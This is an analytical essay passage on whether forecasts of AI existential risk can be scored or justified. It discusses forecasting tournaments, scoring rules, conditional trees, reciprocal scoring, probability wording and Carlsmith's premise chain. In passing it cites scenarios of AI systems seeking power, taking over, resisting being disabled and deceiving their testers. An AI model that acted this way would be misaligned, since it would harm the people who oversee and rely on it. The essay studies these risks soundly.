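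They admit that this is a matter of degree, which weakens their conclusion a little. A poor reference class may still support a wide range, and a range is sometimes enough. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 2%, someone who can defend "more than 4%" doesn't need an exact figure. But they doubt that anyone can defend even that estimate.

Theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability when the system is simple. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who says before a stakeout that he has a two-thirds chance of catching his man. He can be exact because he has worked out everything except which of six plaster busts contains a stolen jewel. Asteroids are a real example. Nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear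 tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need by assuming that it would match the brain. Even if they are right, we can't infer from their estimate whether people could control the machine. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps doesn't help either if each probability is a guess.

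Narayanan and Kapoor accept that giving a unique event a probability can be meaningful, but they argue that the present numbers lack support, though this could change. They also think officials misread the numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. That is roughly a thousand times higher than what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise figures, and that officials then turn those figures back into vague fears.

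They advise governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on the essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. The question is fair because if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either, and a government that plans only for the low figure is relying on an unjustified estimate.

### What the 2022 tournament found

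The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the most thorough attempt so far to estimate these risks. The institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats and the others superforecasters. They forecast, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their figures. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause this by 2100:

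| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

An expert at the upper quartile gave an estimate at least a hundred times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found hardly any quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but because of it they give forecasters' hunches the same weight as anyone else's.

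The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, although it had offered money for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this makes more sense if people were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were weighing evidence methodically. They suggest people did this more freely when forecasting dates too distant to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

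The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled arguing with a dozen anonymous usernames, waiting more than a week for replies and struggling through hasty notes. The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' 3% is the median of those who stayed.

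In the institute's September 2025 follow-up, the specialists had predicted as well as the superforecasters on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, and participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how large they thought the distant risks were. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier suggested that anyone who had to choose between the two groups should prefer the superforecasters, because specialists tend to predict worse.

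This is a weak test, because 38 questions can't rank individuals reliably, and an unreliable ranking would hide a real connection. More questions resolve in 2030. But even humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which group to trust, because both groups expect it. The median expert gave survival a probability of 97%, and the median superforecaster 99.62%. If an observer in 2022 trusted the two equally and humanity survives, the observer's trust in the experts should fall from 50% to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.9962), or 49.3%.

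### Whether a record can expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks.

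Those figures leave out constant factors. With these included, the answers are roughly two billion and two trillion, which strengthens the argument. But the argument also assumes that F and G answer different questions, so F's tiny advantage has to be detected despite the luck in two separate sets of outcomes. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, in which case F and G have identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, and this luck cancels out.

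Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out that case, but it isn't hard. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and x for a true probability below it. With the Brier score, someone who says p when the true probability is q expects to lose (p − q)² more than someone who says q. So F's average lead on such a question is (ε − x)², and averaging over all values of x from 0 to ε gives

average lead = ε²/3

Luck still matters on these questions. If the event doesn't happen, F does slightly better than G. If it does happen, G does better by about 2(ε − x), which is a much larger amount. The variance of the lead on one question comes out at about ε³/3. Over n such questions, F's lead and its standard deviation are

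lead = n × ε²/3
standard deviation = √(n × ε³/3)

F is ahead with 95% probability when the lead is about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

n = 1.645² × 3/ε ≈ 8.1/ε ≈ 810

This calculation assumes that luck follows a bell curve. The actual distribution is lopsided because a few rare events have most of the effect, and accounting for that raises n to about 1,000. The same steps with the logarithmic score give about 1,400. In Narayanan and Kapoor's set-up, only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so the total number of questions is about 100,000 with the Brier score and 140,000 with the logarithmic score.

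| | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 trillion | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic score | 2 billion | 140,000 | 1,400 |

Those 1,000 events are enough because about five of them will happen, and F's probabilities add up to about five while G's add up to ten.

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster says 1% about a long list of events that are really one-in-a-million. If he were right, the chance that none of the first 300 happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none of them happen would already be strong evidence against him. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about errors of this size, and they are wrong that no record could expose them. An organiser would need several hundred independent questions about rare events, such as whether a given bank will fail this month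 or a given volcano will erupt.

But a forecaster's good record on banks and volcanoes might be no evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at one kind of question needn't carry over to a very different one. The calculation with F and G doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that people can learn who exaggerates rare risks in general. They would still have to infer whether that person also exaggerates the risk from AI.

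Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. If she follows the logarithmic scoring rule, her best report is the average, 0.505%. That is about fifty times the lower figure, but it isn't inflated, because it is how likely she thinks the event is. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to infer, from the rule's unlimited penalty for a mistaken 0%, that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range and that estimates will come out too high.

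### No one left to score it

An extinction forecast has a worse problem than rarity, because only survivors can score it. Take a forecaster with a credence of q that humanity will die out, who states a probability of p. With probability q nobody is left to give her a score. With probability 1 − q people survive, and her Brier score is p². The score she can expect ever to receive is therefore

(1 − q) × p²

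Because only survivors can score a forecast of extinction, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by giving extinction a probability of 0, whatever she believes. A scoring rule that normally rewards honesty now rewards everyone for saying that extinction is impossible. The record that survivors see will always favour the reassuring forecaster, even if he was wildly overconfident. Grey and Segerie (2025) make the related point in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people can't learn from failure with existential risks, so they have to act on safety beforehand.

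A prediction of a takeover that left people alive would in principle be easier to score, but the judges would need to be free to meet and publish, and they might not be if AI systems controlled the government.

Extinction forecasts also tend to have distant dates. A researcher who is 40 today and gives a figure for 2100 will be 114 by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that forecasters make bolder, more theory-driven predictions when feedback is slow. Feedback is equally slow for a prediction that fears of AI will look silly in 2100.

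Warnings that work are also hard to score, because if a researcher warns of a disaster and governments prevent it, her forecast looks like a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that it would be "poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck", and they want forecasters to help prevent disasters as well as predict them. Suppose a researcher says that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody acts and 5% if governments do, while a sceptic says it is practically zero either way. Governments act, and there is no catastrophe. That result had a probability of 95% on her view and nearly 100% on his, so an observer who had thought the two views equally likely should now give hers a probability of 0.95/1.95, or 49%. The outcome is almost no evidence against her view and none for it.

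People have argued this way about the Year 2000 computer bug. Programmers made enormous numbers of repairs, and very little went wrong. Believers credit the repairs, while doubters point out that countries that did much less also had few problems. Here we can at least compare countries. We can't do that with a danger to all of humanity, because we have no other world where people ignored the warnings.

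A claim that AI is safe can also become false because officials believe it and drop the precautions that were keeping AI safe.

The same difficulty affects what a probability of doom means. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is tiny partly because people would try to deflect it. That doesn't mean nobody needs to deflect asteroids. Forecasters can leave human action out of an asteroid estimate, but not out of an AI estimate, because people build AI and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. So a researcher who says "10%" should also say what she assumes people will do about the danger.

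### Dated signs along the way

Since the final outcome is so hard to score, forecasters can look for earlier events that bear on it. It is hard to find events that are likely enough for forecasters to learn from and closely enough connected to the disaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock compare two signs of nuclear extinction. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the risk enormously, but it is so unlikely that a forecaster who waited for it would almost certainly learn nothing. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are thousands of times more likely but would hardly change the risk.

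A *conditional tree* organises such signs. The forecaster states how likely a sign is, and then how likely the final outcome would be with the sign and without it. Here are two invented forecasters and a sign that might appear by 2030:

| | Chance that the sign appears | Extinction risk if it does | Extinction risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% |
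| Sceptical | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.15% |

If the sign appears, an observer who had trusted both forecasters equally should now give the worried forecaster's view a weight of 0.2/0.21, or 95%. If it doesn't, the weight should be 0.8/1.79, or 45%. In either case the observer can score only the forecast of the sign. If the sign doesn't appear, the two forecasters still disagree about the remaining risk by a factor of a hundred, and nothing that happened in 2030 shows which of them is right.

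In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking them to name events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, usually sceptical about AI risk, estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

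One of the most informative questions was whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives somewhere by 2030, for example by freezing assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or by stopping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another was whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that had been seeking power. On average, the questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The Metaculus exam for "human-machine intelligence parity" was among the less informative questions, as its result would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by about 0.14%.

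Even the best questions would settle little of the uncertainty. The question about restrictions on people's lives would settle about 3.6% of it. The top-ranked question would settle 6.3%, but it asks about a disaster in which AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response fails. These estimates come from only eight people, who spent no more than a minute on some of their answers. Still, they suggest that a researcher could correctly forecast every milestone of the next few years without resolving most of the dispute about extinction.

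The two sides also disagreed about which evidence mattered. The superforecasters mostly wanted evidence of concrete harm caused by AI, while the experts cared more about how capable the systems had become and whether anyone had managed to align them, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals people intend. So a worried researcher may think decisive evidence has arrived while a sceptic is still waiting for any. It would help if researchers on both sides published in advance which events would change their estimates and by how much.

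### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A forecaster can allow for governments acting on her forecast by giving one probability for a world with a policy and another for a world without it. The difference between the two need not be the policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the example of masks in the Covid pandemic. A forecaster may be sure that requiring masks saves lives and still expect more deaths where governments require them, because governments act when the pandemic is bad.

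Made-up numbers show how large the distortion can be. A wave of infection is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mask rule, a severe wave kills 100,000 people and a mild one 20,000. A mask rule cuts deaths by a fifth in both cases. The government requires masks in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. Then

expected deaths with the rule = 0.8 × 80,000 + 0.2 × 16,000 = 67,200
expected deaths without it = 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 = 36,000

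Both forecasts are correct, yet a careless reader would conclude that masks nearly double the number of deaths.

Forecasts about AI have the same problem. Governments are most likely to halt AI development after a frightening incident, so an honest forecaster might give a higher chance of catastrophe if a halt occurs than if it doesn't, even if she thinks a halt would help prevent one. Christiano's rewritten forecast counts only if nobody forces the leading companies to slow down before November 2029. One reason governments might leave them alone for three years is that nothing alarming has happened. The forecast would then be void in many of the most dangerous cases and count in many of the calm ones, so his coin-flip estimate could look too high even if he was right about the danger.

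Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest instead asking forecasters what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with their forecast for the world as it is. The difference estimates the effect of the policy itself. But the government won't introduce the policy immediately, so nobody will observe what would have happened, and no ordinary scoring rule applies.

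Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk cannot be scored. We will see at most one of the two futures, with restrictions or without them, and if people survive it, no one will know how close they came to catastrophe.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal scoring* is the best-developed attempt to reward careful forecasts on questions that will never be resolved. The organiser divides good forecasters into separate teams and pays each one according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. They get feedback within days, even on questions about 2100.

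The idea is that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully. Karger, Monrad and colleagues admit that this isn't guaranteed. Suppose that three people must say how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all do the research and say 500 million. They could also all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say zero without thinking, and nobody would gain by deviating. The method needs some assumptions to rule out the lazy answers:

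- At least one participant will always do the research, and the others know this.
- People who do the research will arrive at about the same answer.
- Nobody can find out what the other team is going to say.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things for the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. Some expected Brier scores, some expected reciprocal scores, and a control group knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure of accuracy, the reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group, and both beat the control group. On a measure that included people's stated uncertainty, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

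This is encouraging, but the horizon was less than four weeks. And as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the experiment wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because participants had to match a panel of superforecasters who were themselves predicting the real outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method works for such questions but doubt that it works for extinction by AI. If there is little evidence to find, more research won't make people's estimates more accurate or more alike. Participants in any future tournament can also look up the old medians of 3% and 0.38% and start from those. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that the reasoning fails if forecasters can use lazy shortcuts, and that teams may agree because they share a misconception.

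The method also penalises anyone who knows something that others don't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that in large teams somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article but not for a confidential test inside an AI company, which outsiders have no chance of finding. A researcher who had seen an alarming or reassuring result, and couldn't talk about it, would score better by forecasting as if she hadn't seen it.

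In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views also gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. This may be because careful people worry less, or because people often assume that others think as they do, in which case anyone whose own estimate was close to the median would have guessed the median well. The superforecasters had an extra advantage if they knew one another's habits from earlier tournaments. Reciprocal scoring can test whether someone understands what informed people believe about AI risk, which is useful, but not whether those people are right.

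### Sorting the five statements

The five statements that opened the discussion differ a good deal in how much of them anybody could score.

| Statement | What somebody could score | What nobody could score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: if anyone builds it, everyone dies | A survivor could refute it if someone built a superintelligence and people lived. Dated signs would be scorable if the authors named some. | Its truth, since nobody would be left to confirm it |
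| Christiano: a high risk of takeover within three years | A probability for November 2029, once he supplies a number, a condition and judges | Cases in which governments step in, or in which the judges can no longer speak freely |
| Christiano: more like 10% than 1% over the next year | Whether a takeover happens by November 2027. A quiet year would barely distinguish 10% from 1%. | How the risk would have changed if companies had gone faster or slower |
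| The 2023 sentence: reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Nothing, since it has no probability or date | Whether the risk deserves that priority, which depends on values as well as evidence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk | Parts of their reasoning, such as whether restrictions leave AI in fewer hands | The comparison between a world with restrictions and the same world without them |

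## What is lost without qualitative argument, and how arguments can be held to account

Many of the claims researchers make about AI risk will never be scored for accuracy, so the public can judge them only by the reasons the speaker gives. But people who ask for numbers instead of reasons have a strong case, because a speaker who avoids numbers can usually avoid being proved wrong.

### The case for numbers

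In March 1951 American intelligence officials told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay Sherman Kent wrote for his CIA colleagues in 1964, recounts how a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

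Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to stop this from happening again.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Some colleagues admired the chart, but others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" because they thought a writer on these matters could convey only a general feeling. A survey by his colleague Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supports his worry. It found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, Kent's proposal "went nowhere" at the time, though the intelligence agencies eventually took his advice.

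Vague words about probability have done damage. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

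Vagueness also protects the speaker. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* points out that pundits who say "may" or "could" can claim credit if the event happens and deny having predicted it if it doesn't. It also describes a survey of 1,700 people, most of whom took a "real possibility" to mean somewhere between about 20% and 80%. *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (Tetlock, 2015) proposes that politically mixed panels of readers estimate what a pundit meant, publish the figure, and invite the pundit to correct it. The economist Larry Summers had written that risks "tilt heavily" towards inflation below official targets. Tetlock's panel read this as somewhere from 70% to 99% and settled on 85%, while superforecasters gave the same outcome 72%. A panel could also estimate what Paul Christiano means by a "high risk" of takeover, and he could correct the figure.

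The best evidence on how the public reads such words comes from climate science. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches a fixed probability range to each of its phrases, so that "very likely" means more than 90% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from the panel's reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Of those who saw only the words, 27% understood them as the panel intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw the ranges in brackets, according to a 2014 SciDev.Net report by Verma, Howgego and Padma. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the great majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

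Numbers help a good deal, but 60% of readers still gave the wrong figure with the right one in front of them. Budescu suspects that the readers' own opinions about the weather influenced their answers. N. H. Ravindranath, one of the panel's authors, saw no reason to change the system, because none of the policymakers from 195 countries had seriously objected to it. That is weak evidence that the system works, since people who misread a phrase don't usually know that they have.

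Probability phrases work especially badly for AI risk because most of the disputed estimates are low. The next table gives the narrowest phrase that fits each of four figures from earlier sections.

| Estimate | Kent's phrase | The IPCC's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, the median superforecaster on extinction | none, because the chart's lowest band starts at 2% | exceptionally unlikely |
| 5%, the median AI author on extinction or similar disempowerment | almost certainly not | very unlikely |
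| 15%, Lina Khan's chance of doom | none, because it falls between two bands | unlikely |
| 50%, Christiano on takeover if companies go at full speed | chances about even | about as likely as not |

Somebody who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything would hardly want to tell the public that it will "almost certainly not" happen. Kent himself wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" makes it sound negligible. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of the IPCC, which recommends "unlikely" over positive wording such as "a small probability".

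Fine distinctions between probabilities can carry real information, though Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubts that 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 differ by more than the analyst's conviction. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world events between 2011 and 2015. They rounded the forecasts to the kinds of categories that words provide, including the seven that American intelligence agencies now use, and found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. This was also true for forecasters without much education or skill with numbers.

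### What "10%" leaves out

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, worries about AI because of a three-step argument: machines far more capable than people are possible, they may be possible soon, and they may have goals unlike ours. Suppose an editor short of space replaces this argument with "10%". The table shows what readers could have done with the argument.

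| Step | How a critic could attack it | What evidence would bear on it | What it means for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more capable machines are possible | Argue that progress will run into limits on chips, energy and research | Whether systems stop improving as developers run short of these | Whether to prepare at all |
| They may be possible soon | Accept the first step but expect a century of gradual change | How fast AI takes over AI research itself | How quickly laws and emergency plans need to be ready |
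| They may have goals unlike ours | Argue that training reliably gives systems the goals people want | Whether systems deceive their testers, and whether developers can prevent it | How much to spend on alignment research and on testing before release |

Readers who see only "10%" can't do any of this. They can't even tell whether two people who give that number share a picture of the danger, as Ruth and Owen did. Two researchers can both say 10% and disagree about much of what matters for policy. One may be certain that superintelligence is coming and think it 10% likely to turn on humanity, while the other thinks it would certainly turn on humanity but has only a 10% chance of ever existing. If a laboratory announces a sudden leap in ability, the second researcher's estimate might rise to 60% while the first one's stays at 10%. If a new training method turns out to make systems dependable,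 the first researcher will worry less. The second has good reason to worry less too, but must first give up the certainty that superintelligence would turn on humanity.

A risk also has to be weighed against the benefits of taking it and the dangers of not taking it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You refuse because you know that the jump would save only five minutes and that waiting is safe. If one of your relatives were bleeding to death, five minutes might be worth the 1%. People who disagree about AI often disagree about what going ahead would gain and whether waiting is safe. Some expect AI to bring cures for diseases sooner, and Narayanan and Kapoor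 doubt that holding it back would be safe.

People can keep repeating a number after its meaning has been lost. Lina Khan could offer her 15% as a sign of optimism because people had begun to trade figures for p(doom) like scores, some as high as 99%, and 15% sounds optimistic beside those. The equivalent in Häggström's taxi would be a driver who says he will probably make it and has only a 15% chance of killing everyone. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* remarks that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves", and they don't carry much meaning by themselves either. A 1% risk is frightening when it is the risk of killing everyone in the car, and the figure loses that meaning when it becomes a score.

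### Speakers who cannot honestly name a number

Some researchers have reasons for concern but no probability they would stand behind. Kent's analysts had the same trouble. Custom did not allow them to write that something was impossible to estimate, and if they tried, some officials asked what they were being paid for. Others flattered them as the experts, said that accuracy wasn't expected, and warned that if they refused, people who knew far less would be asked instead. Interviewers who ask for a p(doom) put researchers under much the same pressure.

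A researcher who gives in to pressure for a number risks *false precision*, stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social effects of technology, argue that numbers about the future acquire an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make the people who quote them look like experts. Reassuring numbers have this effect too. One example they give is a paper that, by their account, suggests systems built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%.

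The evidence on whether numbers mislead is mixed. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to back risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics had feared. But professionals who produced numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially the less accurate ones. A sensible public may therefore handle a researcher's 10% estimate well, while the researcher becomes overconfident in it. The 888,328 forecasts don't show that such an estimate would be accurate, because the organisers chose only questions that judges could later settle.

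Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible" for important things that were neither certain nor impossible, and for which they couldn't give odds. He forbade modified phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" because they hint at odds without stating any. "Possible" on its own alerts readers to make plans in case the thing happens. Kent also warned that readers stop paying attention if they meet too many unimportant possibilities.

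Claims that something could happen are stronger as rebuttals to flat reassurance than as warnings. "AI could deceive its developers" gives little indication of how often this will happen, but it contradicts anybody who says that AI can't, and a single well-documented case is enough to prove it. Such claims become useless when nothing could count against them. Kent observes that any horse in a race of ten may win, even one with three legs. A speaker who wants people to prepare for a possibility should describe how it could come about, so that others can look for reasons it couldn't.

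Early warnings often have to be qualitative arguments. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, pointed out in 2026 that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by five or six degrees Celsius, which was too high, but not wildly so. He was badly wrong in thinking that people would take many centuries to add that much, and he rather welcomed the warming. Because he had given an argument, later scientists could replace his figure for emissions and keep the mechanism, which they couldn't have done if he had announced only "a 10% chance of dangerous warming".

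People who can't put a number on the risk can still say what they would do about it. Hinton, for example, could say whether he would support a month's delay to test a new model, or a worldwide halt. Each answer would imply that he thinks the risk is above or below some threshold, as the arithmetic of warning in an earlier section shows. It would also tell voters more than a figure he doesn't trust. People who decline to estimate the risk should therefore still make such comparisons.

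Kent's office also once printed a warning in red across tables that officials had insisted on but nobody could properly estimate, telling readers not to use them without the full cautions. Someone speaking on a podcast can't attach a printed warning, but they can put the caution in the same sentence as the number, where it is harder to cut.

### A probability for each premise

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to combine qualitative argument with numerical estimates. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

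| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
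| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities he gave each premise and put the overall risk at about 5%. Readers can see that the argument is weakest at the third and fifth premises, and anyone who disagrees with a figure can change it and multiply again.

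In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gave no new figures for the premises, but the old ones limit what he can have changed. The product had to nearly double, and raising either the first or the fourth premise to certainty would have brought it only to 7.9%. So either he changed several premises, or he raised the third or the fifth alone from 40% to at least 78%. Readers could not have worked out even this much if he had given only the overall estimates, 5% and then 10%.

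The usual objection is that a long chain of premises makes a conclusion look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the method was flawed because a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

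Made-up figures show how large the error can be. Suppose that AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. With careless companies each has a 70% chance of going wrong, and with careful ones 10%. Taken separately, then, each has a 40% chance, which suggests

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

But the right answer averages over the two kinds of company:

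0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 17.2%

Carlsmith's instruction to assume the earlier premises is the correct remedy. People who followed it exactly would give estimates of 40%, then 62.5%, then about 69%, and the product would again be 17.2%. But the instruction is hard to follow, because people have to imagine that things have already gone wrong twice and ask what that reveals about the companies.

Caution adds to the problem, because someone who never puts any step above 90% can't give a ten-step argument more than 35%, however good it is. The list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's list covers catastrophes in which AI systems seek power but not, for example, those in which people use AI to build weapons.

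These biases can also make reassuring conclusions look too unlikely. "We'll be fine" might depend on developers noticing the danger, admitting it, agreeing on a remedy, applying it, and stopping rivals from ignoring it. At 80% for each step, the chance of all five is 33%, so the risk seems to be 67%. The same mildly doubtful person can arrive at a low risk by dividing up the argument for catastrophe, or a high one by dividing up the argument for safety. A good check is to estimate the chance of catastrophe and the chance of safety separately, each from its own chain of steps, and see whether they add up to about 100%. If they don't, at least one of the chains has a fault.

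Breaking the argument into parts did not produce agreement. Carlsmith asked others to review his report and supply their own probabilities. Nate Soares's overall estimate was at least 77%, while that of David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of such risks, was 0.00002%, a nearly four-million-fold difference. But outsiders can see from the exercise where Soares and Thorstad disagree, and those specific disagreements are easier to investigate than a dispute over the overall estimates.

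### What should count as evidence

Policymakers have to decide how much evidence to require before they act on an argument like Carlsmith's. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on credible evidence, and that governments should help produce it. They proposed testing models before release, requiring companies to publish their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this general approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They warned that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, since companies control much of the research and new systems keep arriving. They noted that tobacco and oil companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They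 listed 15 goals for rules that would help uncover evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

Both proposals would make companies disclose more. They differ mainly about what to do while evidence is missing. On that question, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument in one respect, because a lack of evidence of danger is reassuring only if someone has looked properly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and its tests find nothing. If the tests would catch a dangerous model 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, it falls to 8.2%. A speaker who reports clean results should therefore say how likely the tests were to detect danger.

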